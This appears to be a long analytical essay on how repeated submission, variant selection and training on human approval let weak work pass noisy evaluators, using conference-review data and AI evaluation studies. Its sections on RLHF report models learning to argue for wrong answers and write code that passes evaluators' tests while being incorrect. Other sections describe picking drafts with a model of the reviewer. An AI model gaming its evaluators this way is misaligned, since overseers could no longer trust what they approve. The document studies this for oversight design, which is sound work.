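The economist Aleksey Tetenov derived this condition for statistical approval tests in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). A test that wrongly approves 5% of bad proposals deters people who know their proposals are bad if a trial costs a tenth of what approval is worth, but attracts them if it costs a hundredth.

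As the cost approaches zero, F has to approach zero too. If an attempt costs $2 and acceptance is worth $2,000, F has to be below 0.1%. At the bar fitted to NeurIPS 2021, work at the 25th percentile has a 2.9% chance of acceptance per attempt. Raising the bar to lower that chance to 0.1% would also cut the chance for work at the 90th percentile from 62% to 19%. The stronger work would still get in after about five attempts on average, but only if its authors kept resubmitting it and someone reviewed it each time.

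A stricter standard doesn't help with evaluators who occasionally don't examine the work. In the earlier example, where one panel in a hundred accepts half of what it sees regardless of quality, F can't fall below 0.5%, however strict the other panels are. Anyone whose cost of submitting is less than 0.5% of the value of acceptance still gains by submitting bad work.

If a generator knows that its work has a flaw the evaluator always misses, almost any submission cost will be too low to deter it. At the other extreme, a formal proof checker meets Tetenov's condition at any cost above zero.

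### What changes when the generator is an AI system

Adda and Ottaviani also consider applicants who are embarrassed by rejection. If the embarrassment is equivalent to a loss of d, the minimum chance of acceptance they need to submit rises from c/v to (c + d)/(v + d). Suppose acceptance is worth 100, submitting costs 1 and the embarrassment is equivalent to a loss of 10. The author then needs a 10% chance, while an anonymous account with no reputation needs only 1%, which lowers the cutoff in the fitted model from the 45th percentile to the 14th. People who submit AI-written work under their own names still risk embarrassment.

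An AI system can also look extremely patient because its attempts are quick. In Zhang and colleagues' model, η is the discount factor for one round of waiting, so it depends on how long a round takes. Suppose waiting a year reduces the value of success by 10%. With one attempt a year, η is 0.9, and with V = 2 it is worth persisting with work above the 43rd percentile. With one attempt a day, η is about 0.9997 and the threshold falls to the 2nd percentile, even though the submitter is just as impatient. An evaluator that answers within a day therefore encourages far more persistence than a conference that takes months, unless something else penalizes each attempt.

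A generator's knowledge of its own quality makes less difference than one might expect. Compare one that knows exactly how good each piece of work is with one that knows only how many times it has failed. The second should become more pessimistic after each rejection and stop when its chance falls below c/v. With the bar fixed at its NeurIPS level and a new panel for every attempt, the fitted model gives these results:

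| Cost as a share of value | What the generator knows | When it stops | Share of all work accepted | Below-median share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Exact quality | Never tries work below the 45th percentile | 55% | 10% |
| 10% | Only its past failures | After 3 attempts | 41% | 14% |
| 1% | Exact quality | Never tries work below the 14th percentile | 86% | 42% |
| 1% | Only its past failures | After about 50 attempts | 82% | 39% |

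At a submission cost of 1%, the well-informed generator gets slightly more below-median work accepted than the ignorant one, because it knows that even weak work will probably be accepted if it keeps submitting. Making AI systems better at judging their own work would therefore do little to protect an evaluator as long as attempts are nearly free. It would help only if the generator had a reason to hold weak work back, such as a fee or a limit on attempts.

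A submission cost deters a generator from submitting work it predicts will be rejected, which may not be the same as bad work. A system trained on human approval might hold back good work that looks unconvincing and submit bad work that looks polished. This can't happen in Adda and Ottaviani's model, where better work always has a higher chance of acceptance.

All of these models also assume that whoever decides to submit bears the cost and gets the reward. When someone tells an AI agent to get a change accepted, the agent may keep submitting without weighing the computing bill, let alone the reviewer's time. The person paying the bill could limit the number of attempts, but has little reason to consider the reviewer's time when setting that limit.

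The runaway loop in Bergstrom and Gross's model also ends only because the supply of papers is fixed. Each author has one manuscript, so in the worst case every author submits it. A generator can always produce another attempt, so submissions can keep growing until computing becomes too expensive or the evaluator refuses to read more.

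## How people judge AI output, and what selection for their approval does

When two experts compare a piece of AI-written professional work with a human version, they agree on which is better about 71% of the time. In the model fitted to NeurIPS, two committees ranking a random pair of papers would agree 69% of the time. The conference estimate is therefore a fair guide to how noisy people are when they judge long, open-ended AI output. It is a worse guide to how much bad output they approve, because developers train AI systems on human approval, which can favor output that exploits mistakes reviewers make every time.

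### Turning agreement into r

Studies of AI output usually report how often two raters prefer the same output, while the conference experiments give a correlation, r. If scores follow the same bell-curve model as before, this formula links the two:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Solving for r gives r = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2)). Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, which gives r = 0. Agreement of 60% gives r = 0.31, about the same as for two individual NeurIPS reviewers, and 77% gives r = 0.75.

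The formula assumes that the pairs are random and that raters can't call a tie. If researchers keep only pairs with an obvious winner, agreement goes up even though the raters haven't improved. If one system wrote all the outputs and they are about equally good, agreement goes down.

### How often people agree about AI output

The 71% figure comes from *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on tasks from many occupations. Graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of AI work, so they weren't rushing. Other experts later reviewed work by the model GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's version, and they preferred GPT-5's in 23% of their ratings. GPT-5 had won 39% of first comparisons, so after a loss its chance of winning with a new grader was about 60% of its original chance. At NeurIPS, a rejected paper kept about two thirds of its original chance of acceptance. The experts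 who reviewed GPT-5's losing work could see from the rating form that an earlier grader had preferred the human version, which may have discouraged reversals.

Agreement is similar for long research reports written by AI. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The paper's kappa values imply agreement of about 75% for law and regulation and 67% for the arts.

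Agreement ranges more widely for shorter answers. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 preference labels and gives 60% to 75% as the usual range.

In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six criteria, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. That is almost the same as the agreement between NeurIPS committees, even though these scores came from individuals. The ideas came from six systems, so their quality may have varied more than that of conference papers. The experts agreed least about soundness, the criterion that matters most for catching bad work.

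| What raters judged | Agreement | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers (*TaP*) | nearly 80% | 0.8 |
| Research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | 71% | 0.62 |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 0.61 |
| Research ideas (*InsightPro*) | 69% (from r) | 0.57 |
| Conference papers, two NeurIPS committees | 69% (from r) | 0.56 |
| Conference papers, two NeurIPS reviewers | 60% (from r) | 0.3 |

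The values of r are rough, especially where raters could call a tie. Still, a single expert judging AI work seems about as consistent as a whole NeurIPS committee, and more consistent than a single NeurIPS reviewer.

### When the same person judges twice

A generator that sends every attempt to the same person can exploit only that person's own inconsistency, which the conference experiments couldn't measure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it for chatbot answers. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

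Some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, so reversals were probably rarer than 32%. If we ignore that possibility, 68% implies a correlation of 0.54 between the same person's judgements three days apart. If two different people agreed only as well as two NeurIPS reviewers, about a third of the noise would persist between attempts and the rest would be new each time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that having the same reviewer judge every attempt protects less than one might hope.

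People may also have no settled opinion about what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people labelling AI output often make up a preference on the spot, particularly on questions of value. They found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting many labels would not average it all out. When they removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A generator could exploit the random part of this inconsistency by asking again, and the systematic part by learning which wording makes people more likely to approve.

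### Judging AI safety proposals

Proposals for AI safety research are unusually hard to judge because nobody can look up the right answer, and even doing the research may not settle whether it was worth doing. For the benchmark in *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Comparing the scores of researchers from different pairs shows whether discussion moves people towards a view shared by those who weren't part of it.

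Discussion alone didn't increase agreement between researchers from different pairs. They agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion and 49% after, both close to chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements made after discussion in which a researcher reported strong confidence, and there were just 65 of those comparisons.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which the researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores often came from different people. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

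The 77% figure therefore describes clear-cut cases. Someone who has to judge every proposal is closer to the 53%, or an r of about 0.1. With the NeurIPS bar, an r that low would raise 25th-percentile work's chance of being accepted at least once in ten attempts from 26% to 82%. But one model wrote all the proposals, so the researchers may have disagreed partly because the proposals differed little.

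Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal. This kind of noise can change from one review to the next, since another reader may not make the same mistake. Other disagreements came from different views about how well a technique would work, and a researcher is likely to hold the same view when judging the next attempt.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two outputs 77% of the time. The chance that five raters all pick it is 0.77^5, or 27%, so at least one of them picks the worse output 73% of the time.

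This example treats 77% as accuracy, but in *TASTE* it is agreement with a label that another researcher supplied, and that researcher can also be wrong. If two raters are each right with probability a and make independent errors, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This puts each rater's accuracy, a, at 87%. At that accuracy, the worse output wins at least one of five comparisons 51% of the time. If raters make errors independently, their rate of agreement understates their accuracy, because they disagree whenever only one of them is wrong.

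Shared errors have the opposite effect, because raters who make the same mistake still agree. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students judged whether computer programs were correct. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with actual correctness.

If the students' verdicts had only correctness in common, the correlation between two students would be 0.49², or 0.24. The rest of their agreement must come from something else they responded to in the same way. Simple tests are a likely candidate, because passing the two easiest tests correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts and so predicted approval better than correctness did.

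*The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports an extreme case in which ten volunteers read transcripts and judged whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work. They agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.13), yet their majority verdict was wrong in all 15 cases where the system had complied. The test was small and deliberately difficult, and these errors were unfair rejections rather than mistaken approvals, but it shows that reviewers can disagree often and still share a bias.

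### Code reviewers and patches they had already merged

Code reviewers can be inconsistent too, even though they can run tests and usually know what a change is supposed to do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted 68% of the previously merged patches and asked for changes to the rest.

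Not all of the 32% is noise. Standards may have changed since the original decisions, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They may also have recognised some patches, which would make their judgments look more consistent than they are. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%. Many of the rejections were close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the merged patches as at least 80% of the way to something they would accept.

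The comparison with NeurIPS, where a second committee upheld about half of the first one's acceptances, depends on how selective the maintainers normally are. If they accept half of the patches they see, re-accepting 68% corresponds to an r of 0.54, close to the NeurIPS value. If they accept 60%, the same re-acceptance rate corresponds to an r of only 0.31.

If all 47 patches deserved to be merged, the true acceptance rate (T) was 68%. There is no matching estimate of F, because nobody independently established which AI patches deserved rejection. METR allows for noise by dividing each AI model's score by 68%, and concludes that about half of the AI patches that pass automated tests would not be merged. Dividing by 68% corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. For example, a model with a raw score of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. If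 maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, only 41% of that model's patches deserved acceptance.

The maintainers saw several models' attempts at the same issue, one round at a time, so the study also tested whether people get stricter with repetition. They didn't get noticeably stricter. Each further round raised the chance of acceptance by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, plus or minus about 7. Maintainers might have reacted differently if all the attempts had come from one generator and they had known it.

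Reviewers may also be stricter when they know that AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, if it had passed automated checks. They were less willing to accept AI-written changes in all eight categories, and their experience made no clear difference. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. Busy reviewers may behave differently from how they answer a survey, though. A general suspicion of AI code would also lower T, not just F.

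### What happened when models learned from approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences, then train another model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

The researchers used two small models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model built for the task and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, because they wanted to imitate how students checked code.

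Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The next table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, and the chance that at least one of two wrong attempts from the model before training would pass if reviewers' errors on each attempt were independent.

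| Task and reward | F before training | F after training | Two attempts before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 50.4% |

Training raised a wrong output's chance of approval almost as much as a second, fully independent attempt would have. It also takes no extra reviewer time, and it helps the generator again on every later attempt. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved.

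The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

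A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, suggests that ordinary training would have a smaller effect. They examined the code and found that training had cut off most of each passage, so in about 86% to 88% of cases the model didn't get enough text to work out the right answer. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

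The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the sign of gaming disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. In their ICLR blog post, they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

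The two results are consistent if training favours being right or looking right, whichever is easier. When the model could find the answer and the reward model could check it, accuracy improved. When neither was possible, the model could raise its reward only by being more persuasive. The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate for everyday question answering, but they may be relevant to work that neither the system nor the evaluator can check, including much safety research.

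More recent studies point to the same weakness, though they don't repeat the full experiment. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people earned bonuses for correctly judging AI answers, half of which were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw an explanation that only supported the answer, and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides. A system that learns to leave out the case against its answer could therefore get more mistakes approved.

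*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained a model on a flawed approval signal. Ordinary training barely changed how often the model wrongly agreed (47.4% before, 47.9% after), so a flawed signal doesn't always make a model worse. When the training data included labels for how strict the evaluator was, asking for a strict evaluator lowered the rate to 21.6%. The method worked in only six of nine runs.

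### Why training can do more than repeated submission

Repeated submission gets bad work through when a reviewer eventually approves it by chance. During training, chance approvals mostly cancel out, because an approval of one output is as likely as not to be followed by a rejection of a similar one. But when reviewers consistently make the same error, the mistaken approvals recur, and training reinforces whatever in the outputs prompted them.

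Suppose reviewers approve 8% of ordinary bad outputs but always miss one particular flaw, which appears in 2% of bad outputs. F is then about 10%. If training makes that flaw appear in half of bad outputs, F rises to 54%, although the reviewers haven't changed. An audit that tested the reviewers on outputs from before training would still put F at about 10%.

The acceptance odds estimated from NeurIPS leave out the effect of training for approval, because the submitted papers didn't come from a model trained on those committees' verdicts. Wen and colleagues' results correspond to a shift in evaluators' verdicts of about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations of noise. At NeurIPS, a shift of 0.6 would raise the chance of acceptance for work at the 25th percentile from 3% to 10% per attempt, and from 26% to 65% over ten attempts. Given the critique, 0.6 may be too high for well-run training, but longer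 training or a weaker check could produce a larger shift.

As well as being trained, a generator can use a model of the reviewer to choose privately which draft to submit. How well this works depends on how predictable the reviewer is. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted people's clear preferences 72.8% of the time. On safety proposals, the best model in *TASTE*, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels only 60% of the time. At least for the models tested, picking the safety proposal a reviewer will like is much harder than picking the chatbot answer a user will like.

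Repeated submission can also look like an ordinary way to work. *GDPval* estimates how much time professionals would save by asking for new versions until one is good enough. If each review takes R minutes and a version wins with probability w, getting a winning version takes about R/w minutes with unlimited tries. For GPT-5, that is 109/0.39, or about 280 minutes, compared with 404 for doing the task by hand. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, it is about 870 minutes. The formula counts every approved version as a success, so some of the saving may come from accepting work that another expert would have rejected.

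### Where the conference estimate should go up or down

Conference review is most like judging open-ended work on its merits, with no answer key. The table shows how the odds of accepting bad work probably differ in other kinds of oversight. The evidence supports the direction of these differences better than it would support any exact size.

| What the person judges | Change to the conference odds | Main reason |
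|---|---|---|
| Research ideas and long reports | Little change before training on approval | Experts agree about as well as NeurIPS committees |
| AI safety proposals | Raise | Researchers barely agree unless the difference is large |
| Short answers used as training data | Raise | Raters agree more, but the system learns their persistent errors |
| Code with thorough tests and a careful reviewer | Lower | Bad code has to get past two different checks |
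| Code that reviewers skim | Raise | The bar is low and the same omissions recur |
| Factual answers checked in a few minutes | Raise a lot | Evaluators approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers even before training |

Even when a question has a correct answer, evaluators are protected only if they can find it in time. The passages in the question-answering experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and evaluators had three minutes with each. The original question writers had no time limit when they made the answer key. A question that is easy to oversee with an afternoon to read can therefore leave evaluators close to chance when they have three minutes.

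The share of work a reviewer approves also matters as much as the noise in their judgments. NeurIPS committees accepted only 22.7% of papers, and many people who check AI work approve far more. If a reviewer approved half of all work but was otherwise as consistent as a NeurIPS committee, work at the 25th percentile would pass 22% of the time on one attempt and 92% of the time at least once in ten attempts. The second figure would be lower if the same reviewer judged all ten attempts, and both would be higher if the generator were trained on that reviewer's approval.

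## What has happened at venues flooded with submissions

ICLR received 11,603 submissions for its 2025 conference, 19,525 for 2026 and about 60,000 for 2027. This growth could come entirely from more people submitting one paper each, so it doesn't show that repeated attempts get past reviewers. The direct evidence comes from a smaller set of cases in which someone made several attempts at one evaluator or picked the best of several variants.

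### How fast submissions have grown

ICLR (2026) published the first two counts. The third comes from a social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026), which includes a screenshot of another researcher saying that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier ICLR conferences combined. Those earlier submissions add up to about 56,000. The 2026 count covers only valid, correctly formatted submissions, so if the 60,000 for 2027 includes invalid ones, the true increase is less than threefold.

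Other computer science conferences are also very large. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved more than 24,000 papers. CSPaper, an anonymous forum and therefore a weak source, puts AAAI 2026 at 29,000. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions on its public list by November 2026. Its programme committee says the two previous editions drew about 800 each, so the number has at least doubled, despite a new limit of five papers per author.

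### Why there are more submissions

ICLR points out in a post about its submission policies that much of the growth came before AI systems could do much research. Tang and colleagues counted 489 ICLR papers with at least two reviews in 2017 and 11,513 in 2025, an average increase of 48% a year. At that rate, ICLR would have received about 25,000 submissions for 2027. An influx of new researchers could explain most of the growth up to 2026, but it would have had to speed up very suddenly to explain 60,000 submissions.

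Resubmissions can also raise submission totals without anyone writing more papers. Suppose conferences reject 73% of papers in each round and authors resubmit a third of the rejected ones. Each new paper then leads to 1.32 submissions on average. If authors resubmit two thirds instead, the average rises to 1.95, and conferences receive 47% more submissions.

People are also writing more papers. Submissions to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review, have roughly doubled in two years. Resubmissions can't explain that growth because authors normally post each paper there only once.

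AI-written text seems to account for only part of the growth in submissions up to 2026. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis which found that AI wrote more than half the text in 9% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. That is about 1,800 papers, while submissions grew by 7,922 that year, more than four times as many. But AI can also write code and run experiments for papers that people write themselves, and a text detector would miss that.

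Submissions can increase without getting worse, since AI also helps good researchers finish projects sooner. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite observational studies that link the use of language models to shorter research cycles and more output. They warn that even though AI makes papers easier to produce, this doesn't by itself prove that AI caused the rise in submissions.

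ICLR accepted 45% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, but its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. The rate could have fallen because submissions got weaker or because the conference raised its bar, so acceptance figures don't show whether quality has changed.

### Papers that AI wrote

More detailed evidence comes from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting experiments. The track received 657 submissions in 2025 (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025, *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*) and about 970 in 2026. For 2026, the chairs required people to write their own papers and use AI only for light editing. NeurIPS (2026) describes how the chairs enforced this rule.

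The chairs used Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and estimates the chance that each contains AI-written text. The paper's score is the share of passages where that chance exceeds 75%. In 2026, 28.2% of the position papers (273 of 969) scored 100%, compared with 8.2% in the 2025 sample. As a check, the chairs tested 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%.

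Testing long passages can exaggerate AI use, because Pangram may flag a whole passage when AI wrote only part of it. When the chairs repeated the test with passages of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. This stricter test probably misses some AI-written papers, since only seven of ten position papers written by ChatGPT scored 90% or more. In a separate check on ten short samples, Pangram did not flag proofreading or light copyediting as AI writing.

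The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another rejected paper or several suspicious solo papers. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or not declared it. For 123 papers that scored between 80% and 90%, the chairs also asked the authors for evidence that people had done most of the work.

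If the 2025 rate applied to all 657 papers submitted that year, the number scoring 100% rose by about 220, while total submissions rose by about 310. AI writing could therefore account for most of the track's growth. But some of those authors would probably have submitted a paper even without AI.

Position papers are probably an extreme case because they don't need experiments. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, only 2.1% of sampled papers scored 100% in 2026. But the share scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in one year, so the 9% estimate for ICLR 2026 is probably out of date.

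A detector shows how text was written, not how good the work is, but some papers contain signs that nobody read them carefully before submitting them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions that have blanks where results should be or notes saying that the reported numbers aren't real. In one paper, notes on five tables describe the values as "simulated placeholder results". Shah found the papers with an automated search and left out ambiguous matches, so there may be more. The notes don't prove that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive.

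An editor-in-chief at TMLR, a machine learning journal, tested how well authors understood ten submitted papers by inviting them to discuss their work. TMLR reports that most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it. The ten papers aren't typical submissions, because the journal was already about to reject them all without review.

Weak submissions take up people's time even when they have no chance of acceptance. For the 2026 conference, ICLR used software to look for invented references, but it often flagged real ones. So at least three people had to check each flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

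### Authors who submit several papers

ICLR's data come closest to showing repeated attempts at one target. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. According to ICLR, about 40% of those came from authors who had submitted several such papers. That is 8% of all submissions, or about 1,600 papers.

ICLR rejected, before review, a quarter of the papers that had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Combined with the overall acceptance rate, these figures imply that a paper without a qualified reviewer had roughly a 12% chance of acceptance. Someone with three such papers would have about a 31% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the outcomes were independent.

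This is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, because an author with three papers may have finished three projects and want every paper accepted. The organisers also said that some of the papers were excellent.

The authors who submit the most papers may be sacrificing quality for quantity. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, and many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference average. Submitting more papers can still produce more acceptances despite a lower rate. On average, 40 papers with a 15% chance each produce six acceptances, while ten papers with a 30% chance each produce three. The NeurIPS chairs seem to have had similar suspicions, because they used a lower threshold for some authors with several solo papers.

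How often people resubmit the same paper to different venues is harder to measure. CSPaper speculates that authors sought another venue for 13,000 papers that AAAI 2026 rejected early, but it doesn't indicate that anyone traced them. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, about a quarter of the total, and could then submit them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, but that was long before AI made submissions easy to produce.

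Some resubmissions are good papers that reviewers treated badly. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that their new submission limits may hurt junior researchers with a backlog of such papers.

### Choosing the best of several variants

The clearest case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that scores AI models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

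In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The researchers also tested their own variants on the live site, where picking the best one gave an advantage even when the variants were identical or nearly so.

Luck alone would normally add far less than 100 points to the best score among identical models. If each of ten identical variants gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard deviation of each score is about 6 points, and the best of the ten would score about 10 points above their average. Luck would add 100 points if each variant got only about 30 votes. With thousands of votes, most of a gain that large must come from variants that voters actually prefer.

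LMArena, the organisation behind the site, similarly objected that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release.

A variant that voters like more isn't necessarily better, though. Voters may have a weakness for flattering answers, for example, and testing many variants helps a company find the one that exploits it best. If the best of the ten identical variants got 27,000 more votes, the 10 points it gained by luck would shrink to about 1. More votes wouldn't shrink an advantage from flattery, because the new voters would have the same weakness.

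Sakana AI, the Japanese company that built AI Scientist-v2, submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, and only one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The company says its staff chose the three from a larger batch, so even the two that fell short were probably better than the system's typical paper.

The result shows that an AI-written paper could pass review at a workshop, where the bar is usually lower than at the main conference. One success in three attempts is consistent with any chance of acceptance between about 1% and 91%. Because only one set of reviewers read the paper, the result also doesn't show whether they recognised good work or accepted a weak paper by mistake.

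OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on one day in October 2026 was far larger, but it is weaker evidence of gaming. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Readers therefore see a selected set of successes, but this selection does no harm if the proofs are correct.

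About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker doesn't accept false proofs, no matter how many attempts the model made. People have to check the other 400 or so manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. That small share includes only the errors found within a day.

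### Whether reviewing has become noisier

A flood of submissions could also help generators by making reviewers less consistent. Tang and colleagues looked for this effect in ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025. They converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated the standard deviation of each paper's scores, and averaged it over all papers. Dividing the result by the square root of the number of reviews gives the noise in a paper's average score.

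| Year | Papers | Disagreement between single reviewers | Noise in a paper's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 489 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| 2019 | 1,554 | 0.104 | 0.060 |
| 2020 | 2,561 | 0.155 | 0.089 |
| 2021 | 2,974 | 0.112 | 0.057 |
| 2022 | 3,375 | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| 2025 | 11,513 | 0.132 | 0.066 |

Disagreement between individual reviewers rose by 38% from 2017 to 2025. The noise in average scores rose by only 20%, because the number of reviews per paper went up from 3.1 to 4.1. Tang and colleagues fitted a curve to the yearly figures, excluding 2020, and found that a doubling of submissions was associated with about 4% more noise.

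However, almost all of the increase had happened by 2022. The conference more than tripled in size over the next three years, but disagreement hardly changed. The rating scale is a more likely cause than the number of submissions. In 2020 reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 6 or 8, and from 2022 to 2025 the options were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. When a scale has gaps, reviewers who would otherwise have differed by one point may have to differ by two or three.

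This explanation fits every year in the data. Disagreement was between 0.096 and 0.112 in the years when reviewers could use all ten numbers, and between 0.131 and 0.155 in the years when they couldn't. Tang and colleagues attribute the 2020 peak to the COVID-19 pandemic, but reviewers wrote those reviews in late 2019.

The ICLR scores therefore give little reason to think that growth had made reviewing noisier by 2025. The NeurIPS experiments support the same conclusion, since the two committees agreed about as well in 2021 as in 2014.

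None of these figures cover the largest increases. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions grew by 68%, while its reviewer pool grew by only 18%. Arbuzov and colleagues found that early agreement among reviewers had fallen further by ICLR 2027.

Fewer reviews per paper would also add noise. Arbuzov and colleagues' model of ICLR 2027 has three reviewers per paper. If reviewers disagreed as much as in 2025, going from 4.1 reviews to three would raise the noise in average scores from 0.066 to about 0.076.

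AI-written reviews could reduce noise and still make review worse. According to an analysis described by Plagiarism Today, 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. If several reviewers rely on the same model, they will tend to agree even when it is wrong, so errors that would have varied between reviewers will tend to repeat.

In *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) collected complaints about the first reviews for ICLR 2027. One researcher posted two almost identical reviews and a third that began with a chatbot's "Certainly!" Another complained that AI reviewers can't tell a paper's ordinary limitations from fatal flaws, which would lead them to reject good work. These posts don't show how common such reviews are.

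At ICML 2026, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a rule allowing limited help from them. Dudík reports that the assigned rule had almost no effect on decisions or scores. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of reviewing with AI.

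If reviewers rely on AI, authors can test drafts on a similar model before submitting. Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which repeated feedback from an AI reviewer helped improve a manuscript's assessment. An author could test dozens of versions this way and submit only the highest-scoring one, which the conference would count as a single submission.

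## Designs that combine judgements differently

An evaluator that allows unlimited attempts can still make itself harder to beat by changing how it combines reviews. In the model fitted to NeurIPS 2021, work of median quality has a 75% chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts. Averaging the scores of three separate committees on each attempt cuts that chance to 40%, but triples the reviewing. Averaging all the scores a piece of work has ever received cuts it to 16%. This requires no extra reviewing, but the evaluator must be able to recognise resubmitted work.

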